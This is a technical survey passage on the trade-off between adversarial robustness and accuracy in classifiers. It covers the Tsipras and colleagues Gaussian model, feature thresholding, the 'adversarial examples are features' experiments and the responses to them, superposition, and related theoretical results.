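A feature's usefulness is the average of yxᵢ, and an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can reduce it by ε. Tsipras and colleagues therefore expect a feature to help a robust linear classifier roughly when the absolute value of its usefulness is at least ε. A standard classifier, by contrast, can gain from any feature with nonzero usefulness.

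Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the exact form of the rule for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and independent noise of standard deviation 1. If the classes are equally common, a linear classifier with weights w has robust accuracy

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂).

When all the means are positive and the weights are non-negative, the numerator is the sum of wᵢ(μᵢ − ε), so any weight on a feature with μᵢ below ε reduces it. The best weights are therefore zero for those features and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, proportional to μᵢ − ε for the others, a rule called soft thresholding. With ε = 0.06, features with means 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03 get weights in the proportions 0.44, 0.04 and 0. A feature just above the cut-off keeps some weight, but much less than it would without an attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove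 that the same weights are optimal among linear classifiers when one class is more common than the other, and only the classifier's threshold shifts.

In the running example, the cut-off for the weak features is their mean, 0.03, which is higher than the budget of 0.0136 at which x₁ alone becomes more robust than the average of the weak features. Between these two budgets, the most robust classifier combines x₁ with the weak features. At ε = 0.02, x₁ alone has a robust accuracy of 95% and the average has 84.1%, but a classifier with the score 1.5x₁ + z has 95.8%. Its standard accuracy is 99.7%, so the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is mild at this budget.

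The cut-off compares the budget with a feature's mean, which does not always show how well the feature withstands an attack. With p = 0.95, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.9, so adversarial training with the hinge loss and a budget of 0.95 would give it no weight, even though an attack of that size cannot reverse its sign. Balcan and colleagues discuss the general problem. Two classes can have the same mean in a feature but distributions shaped so differently that no permitted change makes them look alike. A linear classifier cannot use such a feature on its own, but a nonlinear one might.

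### An experiment on handwritten fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the cut-off in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Each of the 784 pixels is a feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.2. If the two digits are equally common, a pixel's usefulness is half the difference between its average values for 5s and 7s. A pixel therefore passes the cut-off only if these averages differ by at least 0.4.

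| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 98.38% | 94.05% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 92.10% | 70.05% (probably a misprint) |
| Robust accuracy, training images | 13.69% | 76.05% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 14.95% | 74.65% |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 41.08 | 13.69 |

The standard test accuracy printed for adversarial training cannot be right, because it is lower than the robust test accuracy of the same classifier. On the training images, adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy slightly and raises robust accuracy by a large amount, as expected. The ℓ1 norms are consistent with this pattern, since an attack of size 0.2 reduces the standard classifier's margin by 8.2 and the adversarially trained one's by only 2.7.

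The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one put none on pixels below a certain level of correlation. Some of the weak correlations that the standard classifier used may have been due to chance. In a sample of 10,000 images, a pixel that varies independently of the label will still have a correlation of around 0.01 with it, and standard training uses that correlation as if it were informative. The 2018 model assumes unlimited data, so it does not include this second source of fragile weights.

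Tsipras and colleagues then tried to get a robust classifier without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and used standard training on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain number of pixels, including more of them raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. With only a few of the most correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports the idea that the fragility comes from the weak features themselves, since only the features changed and the training method stayed the same.

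The reason selecting pixels beat adversarial training is less clear. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, in their Gaussian setting with unlimited data, minimising the adversarial version of any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss, finds the most robust linear classifier, so selecting features could not do better. But pixels are neither Gaussian nor independent, and the MNIST classifiers learned from a limited sample. Selection by correlation also requires meaningful features to choose from, which pixels provide for this simple task but not for harder image problems.

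### Why attacks transfer between classifiers

The most damaging ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights. Two classifiers trained for accuracy on separate samples from the 2018 distribution both tend to give the weak features positive weights, because these features have positive means in class +1. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, the best attack on either classifier therefore moves the weak features against the label, and the same attack also works on the other classifier.

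The samples do not have to be large. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 labelled examples and weights each weak feature by its average agreement with the label in that sample. With η = 0.03, each estimated weight has the correct sign with probability Φ(0.03 × √1,000), or 83%. An attack of 0.06 based on these signs moves 83% of the weak features in the damaging direction and the other 17% in the opposite direction. The average of the weak features therefore falls by about 0.039 instead of 0.06, which is still more than its mean of 0.03. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the true average drops from 99.87% to about 17%.

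In this model, an adversarially trained classifier gives the weak features no weight, so an attack that changes only those features has no effect on it. An attack transfers between two classifiers here only if both use the same weak features.

### When alternating between attack and refitting fails

The analysis of adversarial training above minimises the loss under the worst attack, using a formula for that attack. Without such a formula, one has to alternate between finding attacks against the current classifier and updating the classifier on the altered examples. Balcan and colleagues show that an extreme version of this procedure can fail even on data like those of the 2018 model.

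They describe training as a game between an attacker, who chooses a permitted change for every example, and a defender, who chooses the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker's payoff is the average hinge loss plus the penalty on the weights, and the defender's payoff is the negative of this. In each round the attacker makes the best attack on the previous classifier, and the defender then fully trains a new classifier on the altered examples, treating them as fixed.

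In the running example with a budget of 0.06, the mean of y times a weak feature develops as follows.

| Round | Attack on each weak feature | Mean after the attack | Sign of the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.03 | positive |
| 1 | −0.06y | −0.03 | negative |
| 2 | +0.06y | 0.09 | positive |
| 3 | −0.06y | −0.03 | negative |

The attack in round 1 is so strong that it makes the weak features informative again, with the opposite sign. Ten thousand features with mean −0.03 predict the label as well as ten thousand with mean 0.03, so the refitted classifier gives them negative weights. This classifier is almost always wrong on unaltered inputs. The next attack pushes the features the other way, which makes them even more informative than they were originally. The weights then become positive again.

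Balcan and colleagues prove that a feature whose mean is at most ε can never keep a nonzero weight of the same sign in two consecutive rounds. They then prove that the weights never converge if ε is more than twice every weak feature's mean and both the number of weak features and the penalty λ are large enough. For η = 0.03, p = 0.95 and weak features of standard deviation 1, their explicit condition for this requires about ten million weak features. With 10,000, no λ satisfies it.

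The cycle in the table occurs whether or not that condition holds. As long as p is below 1, some examples still have a positive hinge loss, and a feature that is independent of the others and has a nonzero mean can always reduce it slightly. Each refit therefore gives the weak features nonzero weights, whose signs keep changing. If the budget is below 0.03, however, no attack can reverse the mean of any feature. The signs of the weights then stay fixed, the attacker repeats the same attack and the procedure converges. For the 2018 model, alternating training thus converges when ε is below η and cycles when ε is above it.

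The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The attacker moves each weak feature by exactly its mean, 0.03 in the example, and x₁ by the full budget. The weak features then have mean zero in both classes, so the defender gives them no weight, and the attacker gains nothing by moving them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier and that it ignores every feature whose mean is at most ε. Substituting the attack formula into the loss and minimising it also produces a classifier that ignores these features.

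One comparison used artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. The alternating procedure reached 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. A second comparison used linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attack budget of about a quarter of the pixel range. With five gradient steps between attacks, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 80% for direct minimisation and 20% for the alternating procedure.

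With one gradient step between attacks, the two procedures were about equally robust. With two steps, the alternating procedure's robust accuracy was about ten percentage points lower, and with three it was nearly twenty points lower. Adversarial training as Tsipras and colleagues describe it computes new attacks at every update, so it is closer to the one-step version than to the full refitting in the theorem.

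The problem is also easy to avoid for linear models. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, develop specialised algorithms that solve the convex training problem directly, even for large datasets. Neural networks lack the formula for the worst attack that linear models have, so cycling is more of a concern for them, but the evidence is indirect. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that such game-theoretic results rest on toy models. It does, however, attribute a related failure in deep networks, the loss of robustness on new data late in training, to memorising non-robust features.

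## Image data: use of weak features and the dispute over the trade-off

Whether the 2018 model applies to photographs depends on whether image classifiers rely on weak features and whether making them robust necessarily reduces their accuracy. The first can be true without the second. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe, for example, data on which standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

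### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the data. For labels of +1 and −1:

- f is ρ-useful if the average of y f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ > 0.
- f is γ-robustly useful if the average of y f(x + δ) is at least γ, where γ > 0 and the attacker chooses the worst permitted δ for each input.

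A useful, non-robust feature has an average agreement with the label that is clearly above zero, but an attack can make it negative. Such a feature is a weak feature, and a robustly useful feature is a strong one.

This definition covers combinations of measurements as well as single ones. In the numerical example of the 2018 model, the rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the strong feature x₁. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.06 changes the average's usefulness to −0.95. A feature that is highly predictive on its own is therefore still weak if an attacker can override it.

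### Training images rebuilt from a robust network

Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter to approximate removing the weak ones from CIFAR-10 images. They first trained the network adversarially against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so an attack of this size changes each by less than 0.01 if spread evenly.

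They then built a new version of every training image x. They started from another training image, chosen at random, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the robust network's last hidden layer. They gave the new image x's label. Features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. Other features come mostly from the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label.

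Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy, ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | Accuracy, ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
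| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacks, yet it correctly classified almost half of the test images under the smaller attack. Attacks with up to 2,500 gradient steps lowered this accuracy by at most two percentage points. Networks whose architecture differed from the filter's gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

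The experiment shows that changing the data alone can make standard training produce a partly robust classifier. The method still depends on adversarial training, which produced the model used to filter the data. The new classifier is also much less robust than that model. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between the rebuilt images and ordinary test images.

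### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether weak features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a new label t and then altered the image slightly so that a standard network classified it as t. A person still sees the original class, so the new label looks wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images only and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

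In one version, they chose t at random, so the strong features were almost unrelated to the new labels. In the other, they shifted every label to the next class in a fixed order. The strong features then predicted the new label very well, but a network that relied on them would be wrong on nearly every test image. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They changed each image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 and at most 3 on Restricted ImageNet.

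| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With shifted labels, the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, even though learning from the visible content of the training images would have led it to the wrong class every time. The small changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary images.

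The 2018 distribution behaves in the same way. Suppose someone reverses every label and moves each weak feature by 0.06 towards the new label, leaving x₁ alone. The weak features are now positively correlated with the new labels, while x₁ has the opposite sign to the new label 95% of the time. The best classifier for the relabelled data has log-odds of −2.94 x₁ + 6z, where z is the pooled weak feature. Its negative weight on x₁ is wrong for the original data, but it still classifies 99.4% of that data correctly because z outweighs x₁.

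Ilyas and colleagues also linked the result to the transfer of attacks between networks. They trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled a standard network of that architecture. This is consistent with attacks transferring between networks that use the same weak features.

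### The published discussion

In August 2019 the journal Distill published six comments on these experiments, along with replies from the original team.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of the comments, concerned strong features in the randomly labelled set. Suppose a strong feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label's value. A network can learn from this small correlation because nothing else in the set contradicts it. To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5% after training on the random labels and 6.81% after training on the shifted ones.

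Part of the 63.3% accuracy with random labels may therefore come from strong features. Goh regards the 23.5% as a weak lower bound, since nonlinear strong features could add to it. The result with shifted labels is more secure, because the strong features led to below-chance accuracy there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern about strong features was one of their main reasons for constructing the set with shifted labels.

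Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any attack. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another variant, a network trained on clothing images labelled by a handwritten-digit classifier reached 91% accuracy on real digits. Wallace concludes that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of one network copying another in this way.

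Engstrom and colleagues accept that the second network copies something from the first, but argue that it copies features. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog", and the next network learns the same association. That association would not help on new images unless green backgrounds really were more common with frogs. On this reading, the two experiments are compatible. Wallace's experiment shows that good accuracy after training on wrong labels is not by itself evidence of weak features, since the copied cues may be plainly visible. But in the CIFAR-10 set with shifted labels, the cues had to fit within a change of 0.5, which makes them weak.

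Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that contain no useful features. Each step moves the image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks on the correct class. The ℓ∞ versions of these attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table shows how often the new network's answers on unaltered test images matched the true labels, which indicates use of weak features, and how often they matched the shifted labels, which indicates use of strong ones.

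| Attack used to build the training set | Matches true label | Matches shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing from the perturbations made by the non-transferring attacks. Even with ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, it followed the strong features more often than the weak ones, so the preference for weak features depends on the attack method.

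Nakkiran also gives an example in which fragility arises without any weak features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. An attack of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels made it fragile.

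Engstrom and colleagues replied that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing flaws such as overfitting will not eliminate the problem. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples do, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. They added that the non-transferring attacks support their explanation of transfer, since these attacks do not carry over to other networks, and networks trained on the resulting examples learn nothing useful.

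The definition of a weak feature is also disputed. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every strong feature has a counterpart that agrees with it on all real data but can be reversed by an attacker. For example, if one pixel is black in every image, adding a large multiple of its brightness to a strong feature leaves the feature's value unchanged on real images, but lets an attacker reverse the sum by brightening that pixel. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a similar construction. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition permits such features, but argue that they cannot explain the result with shifted labels. The attack would change only the useless part of the feature. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a new network would associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

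There is strong evidence that standard networks use some weak features on CIFAR-10. It is less certain how much of their adversarial vulnerability these features explain, since overfitting can also cause it, and even networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

### Weak features without labels

The experiments so far all used supervised learning, in which the network sees a label for every image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether weak features also help methods that learn from images alone. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they built training sets of strong and of weak features by filtering images through a network. They applied three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise.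 To score each method, they fitted a linear classifier to what it had learned and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.79 for strong features and 0.31 for weak ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the ratio for weak features was 0.65 with supervised learning, 0.14 with diffusion and 0.07 with contrastive learning. For strong features, the ratios were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.78. Li and colleagues conclude that weak features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning and are not truly useful.

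This goes further than the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that a feature agree with the label. A shortcut that works on new images is still enough to make a supervised classifier accurate and fragile. The result does suggest that weak features in images differ from those in the 2018 model, which a method that uses no labels could find easily. Because the label shifts all 10,000 weak features in the same direction, their scaled sum z has a variance of 10, while a direction in which these shifts cancel has a variance of 1. Given enough data, principal component analysis would find z first because it orders directions by variance, starting with the greatest.

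Li and colleagues also question the first experiment. They tested networks trained on the supposedly strong features with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks, and found limited robustness to ℓ∞ changes. The robustness almost disappeared when they replaced supervised learning with the other methods. Ilyas and colleagues had measured robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and a feature can be strong in one norm and weak in another, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Still, they make it doubtful that the rebuilt images contain features that are strong for every learner and every common attack.

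### Superposition

Another explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores features. A network in superposition represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, with each feature corresponding to a direction in that space. These directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at a time, as is usually the case on ordinary inputs.

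An attacker can activate many interfering features at once. Suppose 50 features each have an inner product of 0.1 with a target feature. Raising each by 0.1 adds 0.01 per feature to the target's reading, or 0.5 in total. The arithmetic resembles that of an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, but the 50 features need not be related to the label.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the inputs are sparser, meaning that fewer features are active at a time. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attack generally rose with the amount of superposition, but it dropped at one point, where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

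For image networks, Gorton and Lewis have evidence only for an effect of adversarial training on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations down into a small number of features, on the activations of ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, as one would expect if these store fewer overlapping features. But this is an indirect measure of superposition, and there is no known way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be only one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability.

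They also interpret the experiment with wrong labels differently. The perturbations might teach a new network something useful because they activate interfering combinations of useful internal features. The two accounts are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. A network may use weak features in the data and also represent its features in superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines them in the same kind of small network. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 input features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while standard training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network fewer features to store.

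The result matches the 2018 model's cut-off rule, but the experiment's design made this likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of the input. At the highest sparsity level, it was about 0.9, while an active weak feature was at most 0.2 and an active strong one at least 5.4. The network also reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels, so "weak" here refers to a small signal, not to a feature that helps to classify. Elimadi describes the setting as an approximation and proposes tests on real networks as the next step.

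### The measured cost of robustness

The second question is whether robustness on images has to reduce accuracy. In 2018 it clearly did in practice. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and tested each network against attacks of the same size as those used in its training.

| Budget | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after standard training |
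|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 percentage points and raised robust accuracy by 41.9 points. At 2/255, it lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 69. In the 2018 model, giving up five points of standard accuracy gives a robust accuracy of 95%. No network in the table comes close to that, so if CIFAR-10 contains features as strong as x₁, these networks did not learn them.

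Tsipras and colleagues tested whether the loss of standard accuracy arose because the network saw only attacked images. Training on half attacked and half unaltered images raised standard accuracy with a budget of 8/255 to 84.72%, but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. The loss of standard accuracy was much smaller on MNIST's handwritten digits, where standard accuracy was 99.31% without adversarial training, 99.36% with a budget of 0.1 and 97.37% with a budget of 0.3.

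These 2018 figures reflect the networks and training methods of the time as well as the data. A year later, the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 90.83% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the 2018 network had reached only 88.38% with a smaller budget of 0.31. Accuracy fell by a similar amount relative to standard training, 4.4 points for the newer network and 3.8 for the older one, because the newer standard network was also more accurate.

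Reduced superposition is another possible reason for the loss of accuracy. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network has less capacity when it stores fewer overlapping features. If so, part of the loss would depend on the size of the network and not only on the data.

### Do the classes overlap?

The trade-off in the 2018 model requires overlapping classes, and Yang and colleagues deny that image classes overlap. They proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 if any two images from different classes differ by at least 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, in at least one colour value. They also measured the distances between classes in standard image datasets and found them larger than the theorem requires for this kind of attack.

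If the same holds for images outside the datasets, the accuracy lost in the table above is due to the networks or their training, not to a conflict in the data. However, finite samples from overlapping classes can also appear well separated, as they do in the 2018 model with 10,000 weak features. The theorem also does not provide a usable classifier, because the one in its proof compares an input with every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a few of these.

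The separation argument is compatible with the experiments on weak features. Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, standard training may still find a fragile one, as the network trained on shifted labels suggests. But if the argument holds, the fact that classifiers use weak features does not imply that robust classifiers must be less accurate.

### Is the training set too small?

The trade-off in the 2018 model remains even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues studied limited data instead, and traced part of the accuracy loss to the size of the training set. An accurate and robust classifier may still exist, but adversarial training needs more examples to find it. Ilyas and colleagues also expect robust training to need more examples, because in their account a robust learner has to ignore the information in weak features and so learns less from each image.

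Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than the normally trained ones. This seems at first to be evidence against a shortage of data being the whole explanation, since one might then expect the loss of accuracy to shrink as the training set grows.

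The two findings can both be right. With very few images, even a standard network performs poorly, and training on attacked copies acts as extra data. With more images, the standard network learns to use weak features and outperforms the network trained on attacked copies. The 2018 model implies that this gap would remain with far more data, but curves that end at the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 cannot show whether it would remain or close again.

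### Flexible classifiers and small budgets

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier loses little when the attack budget is small. Their setting allows any division of the input space into two regions. They compare the region A₀ that the best possible classifier assigns to class 1 with the region A_ε that minimises robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two regions is at most

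- C√ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners, and
- Cε if the boundary is smooth in a sense that depends on the attacker's norm.

The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that a point of either region lies from the other region. The constant C depends on the data but not on ε. The theorem requires that the class densities be continuous and that, near the boundary, their difference grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

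Morris and colleagues contrast this with the result of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers. They also cite Nakkiran, who argued earlier that robustness conflicts with simplicity and that a richer family of classifiers could avoid the loss. But Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a richer family alone does not remove the trade-off in the 2018 model.

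The two theorems are compatible because they concern different budgets. With only the 10,000 weak features, at η = 0.03, the sign of their average is both the most accurate and the most robust classifier for every ℓ∞ budget below 0.03, so there is no trade-off. At 0.03 the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no classifier does better than a constant answer. The theorem of Morris and colleagues applies as ε shrinks while the data stay fixed, whereas the 2018 trade-off appears when ε is comparable to the distance between the class means in each feature. The strong feature x₁ also violates the assumptions of Morris and colleagues' theorem, since it takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

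In high dimension, a small geometric error can also cause a large loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 only when the average of the weak features exceeds 0.03 instead of 0. Its boundary has moved by 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm and now passes through the centre of class +1, so the classifier misclassifies half of that class. Its standard accuracy falls from 99.87% to about 75%.

The constant C matters for the same reason. For smooth boundaries, it grows in proportion to the dimension if the other properties of the data stay fixed. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets. Its guarantee requires at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where this C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples. Fewer examples may be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a training set of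 realistic size.

### A trade-off that persists for flexible classifiers

Flexible classifiers can still face a trade-off, though a much milder one. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study classifiers learned from n examples when the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input. They measure excess error, which is how much a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier on unaltered inputs. Their results are minimax rates, which describe how fast the excess error of the best learning method can shrink as n grows, for the least favourable data that meet the assumptions.

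They first prove that the excess robust error is at least half the sum of two quantities and at most the full sum. One is the excess standard error, and the other is the share of inputs for which the attacker can change the classifier's output. This share resembles the boundary error, but it also includes inputs the classifier already misclassifies.

The conflict comes from narrow regions in which the more probable label changes. A classifier can ignore such a region and give the same answer throughout, which raises its standard error, or it can follow the change of label, which creates a boundary and exposes the inputs near it to attack. When the labels in such a narrow region are almost evenly mixed, ignoring it removes a boundary and lowers standard accuracy only slightly. A classifier that has to be as accurate as possible on unaltered inputs can ignore fewer of these regions.

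For one choice of smoothness and label noise, with a single input variable and an ℓ2 budget of n^(−1/2), the best excess robust error shrinks like n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best possible rate for standard error, its excess robust error shrinks only like n^(−1/3). This requirement increases the excess robust error by a factor of order n^(1/24), which is about 1.6 for n = 50,000 examples, ignoring constants.

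Both errors still go to zero here, partly because the budget shrinks as the sample grows. With a fixed budget, some excess robust error remains in the worst case even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. The theorem assumes that inputs can occur everywhere in the space, including places where both labels are equally likely, so it does not apply if image classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues believe. It does not require linear classifiers or a mixture of strong and weak features.

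## Earlier Gaussian analyses: attacks without feature types, and feature types without attacks

Convergence rates leave out constants, so they do not give a classifier's error at a given sample size. For linear models and Gaussian data, that error can be calculated exactly. Before Tanner and colleagues built the block feature model, researchers had studied attacks on features of unequal variance with unlimited data, exact errors with limited data when all features have the same variance, and blocks of features with limited data but no attacker.

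### The data's metric and the attacker's

Ilyas and colleagues supplement their image experiments with an analysis of two Gaussian classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ\*. The learner fits a mean and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. The classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. With unlimited data and no attack, the learner recovers the true mean and covariance.

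The Mahalanobis distance, defined by a covariance matrix, measures each change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is the same in every direction, so a change that is small in ℓ2 norm can be large in Mahalanobis distance and have a large effect on the classifier.

For example, take two independent features:

- Feature 1 has mean y and standard deviation 1. Alone, it predicts the label with 84.1% accuracy.
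- Feature 2 has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1. Alone, it reaches 97.7%.

The standard classifier gives features 1 and 2 weights of 1 and 20 and is 98.7% accurate. A change of 0.2 moves feature 1 by a fifth of its standard deviation but feature 2 by two standard deviations, enough to remove all its information about the label. At this budget, feature 1 is strong and feature 2 is weak.

Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues measures the vulnerability of the standard fit. The attacker tries to raise the learner's loss, the negative log-likelihood, but pays a price of C times the squared length of the change. (The printed theorem has the unsquared length, but the proof uses the square.) Up to a constant factor, the average loss rises by

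tr[(I + (CΣ\* − I)⁻¹)²] − d.

For independent features with variances s₁, …, s_d, this is the sum of (Csᵢ/(Csᵢ − 1))² − 1 over all features, provided C exceeds every 1/sᵢ. Features with small variances contribute most. With C = 200, feature 1 contributes 0.01 and feature 2 contributes 3. If the same total variance were split equally between them, they would contribute only 0.04 together. By the theorem, for a given total variance, the loss rises least when all variances are equal, so that the two ways of measuring distance agree up to scale.

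This comparison fixes the penalty on an attack but not its length, and the attacker makes longer changes when some variances are small. The conclusion also holds if the average squared length is fixed instead. An attacker can stretch every input's deviation from its class mean by the same factor. For a given factor, this attack has the same average squared length and does the same damage however the total variance is divided among the features. It is the best attack when the variances are equal, but better ones exist when they are unequal.

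However, the attack can raise the loss without causing a wrong answer. It pushes an input away from the mean of its own class, which may also take it further from the other class. Suppose a third feature had a tiny variance and the same mean in both classes. It would add a great deal to the theorem's measure of vulnerability, but the classifier would give it no weight, so changing it could not affect the output. Ilyas and colleagues write that the mismatch between the metrics corresponds precisely to the existence of weak features, but this is true only if the low-variance directions also carry information about the label.

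Theorem 2 describes the robust fit, which minimises the loss under the worst attack. For budgets below some limit, the learned mean is still the true one, but the learned covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ\* + (1/λ)I + √(Σ\*/λ + Σ\*²/4),

where λ decreases as the budget grows. Without an attack λ is infinite and Σ_r equals Σ\*. As λ falls, every direction gains variance, and the gain is proportionally largest where the true variance is small. In effect the learner fits the spread of the attacked data, which blends the data's metric with the attacker's.

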